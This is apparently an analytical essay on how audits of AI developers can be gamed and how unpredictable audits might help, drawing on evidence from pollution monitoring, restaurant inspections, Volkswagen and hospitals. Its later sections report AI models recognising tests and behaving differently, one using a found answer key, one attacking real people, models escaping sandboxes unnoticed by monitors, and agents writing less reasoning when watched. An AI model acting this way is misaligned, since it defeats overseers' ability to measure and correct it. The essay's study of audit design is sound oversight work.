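Village officials in Java who expected an audit stole less from road budgets, but they also gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. An AI developer could respond similarly, so better audit results may mean that it has reduced its risks, or that it has moved effort from work auditors ignore to work they measure. The second response is "teaching to the audit", after teachers who drill students for an exam and neglect the rest of the subject.

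### When an audit measures only one task

Paying teachers by their students' test scores might make them work harder, but it might also make them drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model that shows when each effect is likely. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can reward only what it can measure. The worker would do some of each task even without a reward, so the reward affects how they divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

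To apply this to AI, take a developer that can put engineers on two tasks. One is keeping records of its monitors' alerts, which auditors check. The other is investigating the alerts properly, which auditors cannot measure. With *m* engineers on records and *u* on investigation, the developer's payoff, in units of $100,000, is

*v* × (*m* + *u*) + *a* × *m* − (½*m*² + ½*u*² + *k* × *m* × *u*)

Here *v* is the amount each engineer, on either task, saves the developer in accident losses. Each engineer on records also lowers the expected audit penalty by *a*, which grows if audits become more frequent or sanctions heavier. The term in brackets is the cost, which rises faster with each engineer added because the developer has to take increasingly valuable people off other work.

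The link between the tasks is *k*. If the tasks compete for the same few specialists, *k* is positive, and more work on one makes the other more expensive. If complete records save investigators from hunting for missing logs, *k* is negative, and more work on one makes the other cheaper. The developer adds investigators until one more would cost more than *v*, which gives

*u* = *v* − *k* × *m*.

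The table compares a developer whose tasks compete (*k* = ½, *v* = 6) with one whose tasks help each other (*k* = −½, *v* = 2). With these values, both start with four engineers on each task.

| Audit reward per engineer on records | Tasks compete | Tasks help each other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 on records, 4 investigating | 4 on records, 4 investigating |
| $300,000 | 8 on records, 2 investigating | 8 on records, 6 investigating |
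| $600,000 | 12 on records, 0 investigating | 12 on records, 8 investigating |

With the largest reward, an auditor would see record-keeping triple at both companies, even though one has doubled its investigation of alerts and the other has stopped investigating them.

That second company isn't necessarily more dangerous than before. Every two engineers it added to records cost it one investigator, so the audit did harm only if an investigator prevents more than twice as much damage as a record-keeper. More generally, suppose each extra unit of measured work displaces *s* units of unmeasured work. Rewarding the measured work helps only if

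benefit of measured work > *s* × benefit of unmeasured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a version of this condition. If the condition doesn't hold, the best policy can be not to reward the measured task, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate.

They use this to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely penalise builders for finishing late. A homeowner can easily measure lateness but not attention to detail. If the builder can freely shift effort between the two, any bonus for speed will lead the builder to neglect detail entirely. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can check quality and safely include penalties for delay.

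Another of their remedies is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A developer could put its investigators on a separate team, so that a rush to complete records before an audit would not take up their time. But the developer would still decide how much money each team gets.

### Cleaner air one day in six

Under US law, counties must keep the particles in their air below federal limits. To save money, many monitoring sites take a reading only one day in six. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar a year at a time, so anyone can find out in advance which days will count. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure the air around 1,193 of these sites on all six days of the cycle.

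The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's readings for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and nearly vanished when its air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around sites with daily monitoring, or around monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

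A gap of 7% could hide a violation. If the gap lasted all year and ground-level pollution varied in proportion to the satellite data, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 14.6 and so meet the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time.

When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on what had been its monitored days and barely changed on the others. So the counties had reduced pollution only on monitored days, without shifting it to other days. Local governments seem to have contributed, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy.

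At sites with monitoring every three days, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Random monitoring dates might also have closed the gap, but the EPA chose a fixed schedule partly because a random one would cost more to administer.

Neither remedy works if the audited party can switch off the monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. AI developers likewise run the systems that produce the logs their auditors read.

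### Restaurants with a few minutes' warning

Health inspectors in Las Vegas arrive unannounced, but they may visit more than one restaurant in the same casino or shopping mall on a single trip. The first restaurant gets no warning, while the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) studied 1,312 restaurants, comparing each one's inspections on trips when it was visited first with those on trips when it was visited later.

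Inspectors gave restaurants that had likely been warned an average of 5.7 penalty points. When inspectors visited the same restaurants first, before a warning was likely, they gave 21% more points and found 31% more of the violations most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference was concentrated in problems staff could fix quickly. The other explanations tested, such as tired inspectors finding less later in the day, did not account for it.

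The effect was smaller in Los Angeles, where surprise inspections detected 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious ones (Makofske 2018, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*). The data did not show which restaurant in a building was inspected first, so the comparison probably understates the value of surprise.

Customers who ate just after an inspection that staff had been warned about may have got safer food, because the staff had fixed the problems. But the inspector's report would have overstated how safe the kitchen was on an ordinary day. The comparison shows how much a warning hides from inspectors, but not how much cleaner kitchens would be all year if restaurants were never warned.

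Restaurants can also learn what a particular inspector cares about. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that in Florida, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. They attribute this partly to restaurants adjusting to the tastes of an inspector they know, and partly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit. A developer that hires the same auditor every year could make the same adjustment, even if it never knew the audit date.

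### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met US pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. In the official test, a car stands on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software used signs like these to detect the test, ran the pollution controls at full strength during it, and turned them down in normal driving.

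Researchers at West Virginia University showed in 2014 that two Volkswagen models that had passed laboratory tests exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads. Portable equipment fitted to the cars measured 15 to 35 times the limit from one model and 5 to 20 times from the other. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software that lowered emissions during tests, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

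Zou compares Volkswagen's cheating to the counties that cut pollution on monitored days, but a secret test date would not have helped with Volkswagen, because its software responded to the test itself. Picking cars at random would not have helped either, because every car of the affected models carried the software. Of the four things an auditor can keep unpredictable, only the method would have made a difference. The road test worked because Volkswagen's engineers had not prepared for it and because it measured the pollution people breathe.

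### Exam results that disappeared

Chicago raised the stakes of its school tests in 1996. A school where fewer than 15% of students reached the national norm in reading could go on probation and eventually lose its staff. From the following year, students in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for elementary school classes where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where the answer sheets had unlikely patterns, such as a block of identical answers from many students.

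By one estimate, teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year, for example by changing answers. After the reforms, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms and not in the others. This fits the theory, because only the weaker classes were in much danger of missing the new thresholds.

The school system then let the two economists check their method. Its staff retested 117 classrooms under close supervision, using a different version of the exam a few weeks after the original (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The table shows the average gain in reading since the previous year, as measured by each exam. A typical student gains about 15 points a year.

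| Classrooms | Gain on the original exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In the most suspicious classrooms, more than half of the gain disappeared on the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer sheets kept all of their gains, so some of the best results reflected real learning. Their results also suggest that the drop elsewhere wasn't just because unusually high scores tend to fall the second time, or because students didn't bother with a retest that had no effect on their grades.

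The retest was good at exposing cheating but could not expose narrow teaching, because a student who had practised only the kinds of question on the exam would also do well on another version of it. Jacob and Levitt cite other research in which gains from high-stakes testing often failed to carry over to different exams that seemed to test the same skills. Similarly, an auditor who repeated a check on a new sample of logs would catch a company that had cleaned up the first sample, but not one that had prepared for that type of check.

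### Real improvement in hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks.

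After adjusting for differences between patients, the fall in the death rate was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22, so the true effect could be tiny. Still, when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, only about five shuffles produced a change as large. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted fall was 0.38 points.

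Inspectors check things like hand-washing and infection control, but infection rates and other standard safety measures did not change significantly. Instead, an outcome that had little to do with the inspectors' checklist improved, which is the opposite of teaching to the audit. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the researchers suggested staff became more vigilant in general because inspectors were watching. In the model's terms, doing the measured tasks may have helped with the unmeasured ones, and vice versa.

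The benefit faded soon after the inspectors left. If the central estimate is right, about 1,750 fewer of the 1.46 million patients admitted in the surrounding weeks would have died had hospitals kept up the inspection-week standard. Although the visits were unannounced, hospitals knew they were being inspected once the inspectors arrived.

Expecting an inspection can also improve care. In US nursing homes, patients' survival improved as the next inspection approached. In South Korea, deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke fell after hospitals gained their first accreditation, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. Hospitals that met the criteria for patient care, such as tests, treatment and surgery, had fewer deaths than those that did not. This suggests that preparing for accreditation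 reduced deaths, an outcome that was not on the checklist. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so better treatments over the same period may explain some of the fall.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a literature review, counted 15 studies in which accreditation improved clinical outcomes and five in which it did not. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant improvement overall and a possible rise in deaths. This may be because accredited hospitals started to receive sicker patients, but that explanation is less convincing because deaths from heart attacks also rose.

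Some preparation for an audit lasts because the party has no reason to undo it. A restaurant that repairs its fridge for an inspector still has a working fridge afterwards, whereas its counters need wiping again the next day. Staff training also outlasts the visit, at least until the staff leave. A developer that compiles a complete list of its AI agents for an auditor can later use the list to find unmonitored agents, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

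Advance notice does little harm when problems are slow to fix, and may even help by giving people time to fix them. Hospital staff can tidy a ward in a day, for example, but retraining a department takes longer. This could explain why unannounced hospital inspections were no better at detecting problems than announced ones in a Danish trial by Ehlers and colleagues. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* describes the trial and notes that the trial did not examine the effect on hospitals' safety culture. Australia has since made short-notice inspections compulsory for its hospitals, with perhaps 48 hours' warning.

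### How to tell real improvement from cosmetic improvement

An audit score alone cannot show whether a company has become safer or has only prepared well for the audit. The invented figures below describe four developers after audits begin. The auditors check whether staff review alerts on time, but not whether staff check who has access to the models.

| | Temporary effort | Diverted effort | Wrong measure | Real improvement |
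|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed on time before audits began | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Alerts reviewed on time in the audit month | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Alerts reviewed on time three months later | 62% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Access checks done on time, before and after | 70%, 70% | 70%, 35% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 75% |
| Incidents a year, before and after | 20, 19 | 20, 24 | 20, 20 | 20, 10 |

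All four developers get the same audit result, but comparing audited with unaudited periods exposes the one that made only a temporary effort. This comparison requires a measurement that continues while the auditors are away, as the satellite data did for air pollution. For this reason, *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* recommends that hospitals submit quality data between inspections.

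Surprise audits can largely fix this problem, since the developer has to keep reviewing alerts on time for as long as an audit might come. But staff may still be unusually careful while auditors are in the building, as hospital staff seem to have been. To find out what happens the rest of the time, auditors need records from before they arrived that the developer could not have altered.

Comparing measured with unmeasured practices shows whether a developer has shifted effort toward what auditors measure. Unpredictable audits can partly correct this. Access checks are easy to measure, so auditors could add them to the list of possible targets and choose from it at random. The developer would then have a reason to keep up access checks as well as the practices already audited. But adding alert investigations to the list achieves nothing if auditors can't tell a careful investigation from a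 careless one. They would have to find a better measure of investigations or give less weight to the records that compete with them for effort.

An auditor can also compare practices that the official figures include with similar ones that they leave out. For example, a developer with the labelling gap that METR found at Anthropic could report that it monitored all its labelled traffic, even though it left other agents unmonitored.

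The "wrong measure" developer passes both comparisons. It reviews alerts on time all year without neglecting anything else, but it has as many incidents as before, perhaps because its monitors raise alerts about the wrong things. Only comparing audit scores with later incidents would reveal this problem. Hiding the audit date wouldn't fix it, because the developer would just work all year on something that doesn't reduce risk. Changing the audit method could fix it, but only if the new method measured the risk better.

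Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether scores predict incidents. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (2020) reports that restaurants' inspection results predicted small outbreaks of food poisoning in the Seattle area, but it also describes research on the effectiveness of traditional inspections as inconclusive. Some of the hospital studies in the review found fewer deaths at hospitals that complied better with accreditation standards, while others found no such relationship.

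Major accidents at frontier developers are too rare for this comparison, so it would have to use minor incidents, such as an AI agent opening files it had no permission to read. Even these are few enough that chance alone can produce a large difference between years. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, 30 incidents over two years will split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about one time in ten. Better monitoring could also raise a developer's incident count even as its risk fell, because it would notice more of the incidents that occur. It would have less effect on the number of incidents reported by customers or victims.

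## How could an AI developer prepare for the audit instead of the risk?

An audit of an AI developer can go well for three reasons that have nothing to do with lower risk. Staff may have tidied up for the visit. The developer may have tuned its model to tests it knew about, or shown the auditor a version other than the one people use. Or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which can happen even when the developer wants an honest result. Surprise audits reduce some of these problems much more than others.

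| Why the result misleads | Secret date | Secret, changing content | Records of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and documents were ready | Helps | Helps | Help, if nobody can edit them |
| Model was tuned to known tests | Little effect | Helps | Help |
| Auditor tested a different version | Helps if the auditor checks the live system | Little effect | Help, if they show which version ran |
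| Model recognised the test | Little effect | Unreliable | Help most, but can miss things |

### Preparing staff and documents

With six weeks' notice, a developer could clear its backlog of alerts, update neglected procedures and coach the engineers the auditors plan to interview. None of this has to be dishonest, but the auditors would see the company at its best. Keeping the audit date secret makes such preparation much harder.

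Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors see governance records and interview staff as well as testing models. Records that staff made for their own use are harder to tailor to an audit than documents written for an auditor. For example, an auditor checking whether a safety team can really delay a release could ask for the team's messages about the last three releases instead of the policy that gives it this power. The auditor could also wait until the day of the audit to choose whom to interview, and include the engineers who handle alerts at night.

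A developer preparing for an audit can hide only the faults it knows about. Anthropic had agreed to METR's visit in advance, but METR still found agents that the monitors did not cover.

As in hospitals, preparing for an audit does little harm when auditors check something that takes longer to change than the notice period. The times below are rough guesses.

| What the auditor examines | Time needed to change it | Value of a secret date |
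|---|---|---|
| Settings and instructions around a model | Minutes | High |
| Unreviewed alerts, unneeded access rights | Days | High |
| Written procedures | Days or weeks | Moderate |
| Skills of the security team | Months | Low |
| Physical protection of a data centre | Months or years | Very low |

Safety culture is hard to place in the table. Brundage and colleagues include it among the things that change slowly and suit an occasional thorough review, but staff can make a poor culture sound good in an interview. Old messages and records of past decisions would be better evidence.

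### Tuning a model to known tests

If test questions or answers get into a model's training data (contamination), the model can score well without the ability or caution the test is meant to measure. Keeping the audit date secret doesn't prevent this, because the model may have been tuned on the test material months earlier.

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, shows how much familiarity with a test can help. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 2 million of these contests. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The largest companies received the most Arena data, with Google and OpenAI each getting about a fifth.

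The organisers also let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers' institutions had no stake in the ranking, but several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models in it.

Choosing the best result is misleading even if every version is equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Suppose an audit wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If a developer submitted 27 equally unsafe versions and the results were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed. With three versions, the chance would be 27%. Singh and colleagues suggest three as the limit for private testing at any one time. They also suggest barring companies from withdrawing scores, so that readers could see the failures as well as the pass.

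In a more recent case, reported by Reuters in 2025, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its advertising library for scams. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, instead of checking advertisements systematically. The regulators could have searched on any day without seeing the true extent of the problem, though new search terms would have shown them more.

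An AI auditor can likewise write private test questions and replace them regularly. If a model behaved safely on 95% of published questions but only 70% of new ones of the same kind, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the developer had tuned it to the published ones. But the developer's computers usually have to process the questions, so the developer may be able to read them, and a question may be secret only the first time it is used. New questions also make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. Outside experts cannot judge the quality of a private test unless the auditor lets some of them see it.

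### Hiding which answers count

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit designed for a company that might alter its answers when it knows an auditor is asking. In the main example, the auditor tests fairness by comparing how often a model gives a favourable decision, such as approving a loan, to people in two groups.

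Suppose two groups' rates may differ by up to 10 percentage points, and the true difference is 11. The auditor asks about 400 people, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a point, so the company can pass by changing only two answers.

In the new design, the company first answers a larger set of questions, say 2,000, and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them at random, using an encryption technique that hides its selection from the company. With 1,000 people in each group, the company must change 10 answers to bring the difference in the full set down to 10 points. It would still fail about half the time, because the difference in a random 400 can be larger than in the full set. If roughly half of each group gets a favourable decision, the company would have to change about 80 answers to be 95% sure of passing.

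All these changes make the company easier to catch. The auditor can include some check questions to which it already knows the model's normal answer, perhaps because it asked the public version earlier. If the company alters a share *s* of its answers and cannot recognise the *k* check questions, the auditor catches it with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

With 20 check questions, the chance that at least one covers a changed answer is about 10% if the company changes two answers in 400, and 56% if it changes 80 in 2,000.

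The gains were often smaller when Godinot and colleagues applied their method to three real datasets, where hiding the selection often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For the dataset with the most unequal groups, that chance stayed very small even with 50 check questions, because changing a few answers greatly changes a small group's rate.

The tests used simple models that give yes-or-no answers. A frontier model writes long answers that vary each time, and an agent may take hundreds of actions, so deciding whether the company altered something would be much harder. The company still knows that all 2,000 questions belong to an audit, and the model might know too.

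### Testing the version that people use

An audit result can also mislead if the auditor examined a different version of the system from the one the public uses. Singh and colleagues note that a version ranked on Chatbot Arena is not guaranteed to be the one available to the public. Such a mismatch can happen without any attempt to deceive an auditor, since companies update their systems all the time. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Facebook and political polarisation during which the algorithm being studied changed without notice.

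One remedy is a statistical identity check. The auditor sends the same questions to a reference copy of the model and to the live service, then tests whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing methods of this kind assume the service never changes. A permitted update could therefore look like a swapped model. Even if the service had not changed, an auditor that ran the check weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate would get two or three false alarms a year by chance.

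Many other methods require inside access or an honest provider, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). An embedded auditor has some of that access and could compare a digital fingerprint of the model file it tested with that of the file on the live servers. However, it would have to trust the computers that report the fingerprints.

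Even if an auditor tests the same model that customers use, it may behave differently for them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) explains that a provider can change the instructions and controls around a model, so its behaviour can vary by region, customer group, price tier or date. The auditor therefore needs to record those settings and the time of each test. Unannounced checks of the live system are useful because a developer can change the settings within minutes.

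All these checks go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### When the model recognises the test

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out from the style of the questions that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of how well a model can research a topic on the web. The model then found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one example of a wider problem. Models respond to signs that they are in a test, so their results may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

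Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The latest measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or how often considering the possibility changed its behavior.

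Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring that. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The model did so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

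Signs that a model has detected a possible test do not always appear in its written output. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a coding test and 16% in a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training reduced covert actions in tests but also made the models more aware of being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the models recognising the test.

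This could distort an audit most if a model always behaved well once it recognised a test. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 4% of ordinary sessions.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the auditor sees | Cases in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 40 |
| 26% | 3% | 30 |
| 43% | 2.3% | 23 |
| 96% | 0.16% | 1 or 2 |

At 26%, the audit would still give a reasonable idea of the risk, but at 96% it would make the model look 25 times safer than it is. None of the measurements above shows that a real model behaves this way, but an auditor with only the test results could not rule it out.

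A model can also behave worse because it suspects a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought no real people were involved.

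Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This is the central difficulty for an auditor, because either would produce the same good result.

### Why a better average does not help

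Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus the rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it does so in no more than 10% of ordinary use. If other evidence suggests that the differential is −20 percentage points, the true rate in use is

5% − (−20%) = 25%,

and the claim is false even though the model passed comfortably.

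They also prove that an average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently when a session looks like a test. Suppose half the sessions in a study look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model behaves well in every test-like session and in no ordinary one, while another behaves well half the time in both. Both models score 50%, and running more sessions would not distinguish them, so the auditor has to report results for the two kinds of session separately.

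Audits are better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling it out, because a model may behave very differently in tests than in deployment. If a model produces a working cyberattack in a test, it can produce one, whether or not it detected the test. Claims about how often a model misbehaves are weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some safe limit can be wrong altogether.

Neither a secret audit date nor new questions reliably solve this problem, because the model responds to its input, and a new question can still look like a test question.

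### Making tests look real

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make tests harder to recognise. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and plays everyone in it while another model, the target, responds. A copy of the target criticised anything unrealistic in each of the first model's moves so that the first model could improve it. The researchers then showed the target a test transcript and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. If the target couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time.

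| Target model | Test judged more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four improved, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the real transcript more than 90% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how often models recognise tests, because the models were asked directly and could see a real example alongside.

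The extra realism changed what the tests found. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when a scenario made the harm obvious, but went along with harmful requests that arrived gradually within routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour than before, partly because the realistic scenarios no longer contained the blunt provocations that had triggered it. Some of the change therefore came from making different requests, and the tests also strayed further from the behaviour they were meant to examine. Spending the same computing budget on longer audits found more bad behaviour but made the tests less realistic.

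### Evidence from ordinary use

An auditor who reads records of a model's real work does not have to stage a convincing test. Records can also cover things that tests leave out. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reviewed eleven benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model's answers help users check them, for instance by citing sources or admitting uncertainty.

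Vishwarupe and colleagues propose combining records with tests. In their procedure, the auditor takes a task from a test, repeats it with the same model under conditions that match ordinary use, and measures how much the results differ. If the auditor cannot build a believable version of ordinary use, it should report the safety claim as undetermined. The procedure is expensive, its results apply only to the version tested, and developers could tune models to it once they knew the details. So far Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied it only to published accounts of past incidents.

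Reading records directly has a different weakness. Serious misbehaviour may be so rare that a sample misses it. If it occurs in one session in 10,000, an auditor needs a random sample of about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including a case. METR and Redwood Research examined 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI, and a random sample of that size would have a 12% chance. AI tools can search far more records than people can, but they may overlook misbehaviour in the records they search.

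The records may also become less informative. Auditors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so even ordinary use may not show how a model behaves unobserved.

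Actions can be hard to interpret too. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

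*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted to preserve them. By December, AISI's tests showed that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The May report recommends that developers track and publish such changes. If a new model revealed less of its reasoning in writing, an auditor could then rely less on that writing and more on records of actions and on incidents reported by people outside the company.

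## What would unpredictable audits of an AI developer look like, and what would they cost?

Both embedded assessments so far took place with the developer's agreement, so any design for a surprise audit has to come from proposals and other industries. Charnock and colleagues compare four ways to decide when outside evaluators should visit.

| Timing | What sets the date | Main advantage | Main weakness |
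|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Developer and evaluator agree each time | Easy to arrange, so useful for trials | Developer may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result |
| Periodic | Fixed schedule, such as every three months | Evaluators can compare results and check earlier repairs | Developer has time to prepare |
| Event-based | An agreed trigger, such as a serious incident | Sends scarce evaluators where the risk has changed | May come only after the harm |
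| Unannounced | Evaluator picks a random date within an agreed period | Shows the company on an ordinary day | Hard to organise, and developers may refuse |

A spot check could test whether the findings of the last planned visit still hold, and the possibility of one gives the developer a reason to keep up good practice between visits. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that a truly unannounced visit is practical. The developer may need to vet evaluators, issue them laptops and arrange supervision before they can access internal systems. Staff would have to drop other work for interviews, and the developer might have to pause or change a large training run.

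They would prefer evaluators to stay permanently. Developers change their models, tools and monitors so often that findings soon go out of date, and a resident team could track a fault until the developer fixed it. Where that isn't yet possible, they recommend regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Their recommendations do not include spot checks.

However, most of the obstacles to a spot check arise only on an evaluator's first day. Once evaluators have passes, laptops and accounts, a spot check costs little more than an expected one, so a permanent team may be the cheapest way to carry out spot checks.

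### What a resident team could choose at random

Resident evaluators could choose at random each week what to examine. Charnock and colleagues list many records and systems that evaluators could ask to see. The table pairs some of these with ways a developer could undermine the random selection.

| Drawn at random | What the evaluators would do | How the developer could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Check whether the monitors covered each session | Leave some agents off the list |
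| Changes to agents' permissions | Ask who approved each change and why | Grant access outside the official system |
| Closed alerts | Investigate them again from the start | Delete the evidence early |
| Training environments | See whether a model can score well by cheating | Keep doubtful environments out of the pool |
| Model versions saved during training | Test them for deception | Save few versions, or discard them |
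| Staff | Ask how they handled a particular case | Coach them beforehand |

Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. A badly designed one can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic reviews its environments before use, but has reported that some problematic ones got through. A developer may be more willing to let auditors sample its environments at random than to give them full access, because the environments are commercially sensitive mainly in bulk.

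Saved versions matter because warning signs can appear during training and then disappear. For example, a model might start to pursue a hidden aim and later learn to describe it in harmless-sounding words. Someone who tested only the finished model would miss the change.

Interviews may be more useful than documents. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. But staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move awkward discussions elsewhere.

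Resident evaluators may also affect the models they test. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI lab's employees, though the effects were small on average. A model could mistake an evaluator on a company laptop for an employee, so the team should also read records of sessions it took no part in.

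Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that he was not convinced by sampling random AI interactions, because it does not let people anticipate new problems. This is a fair objection to relying on random checks alone, since evaluators would still need to spend much of their time testing for dangers that have not yet appeared in any record.

### Random inspections at nuclear fuel plants

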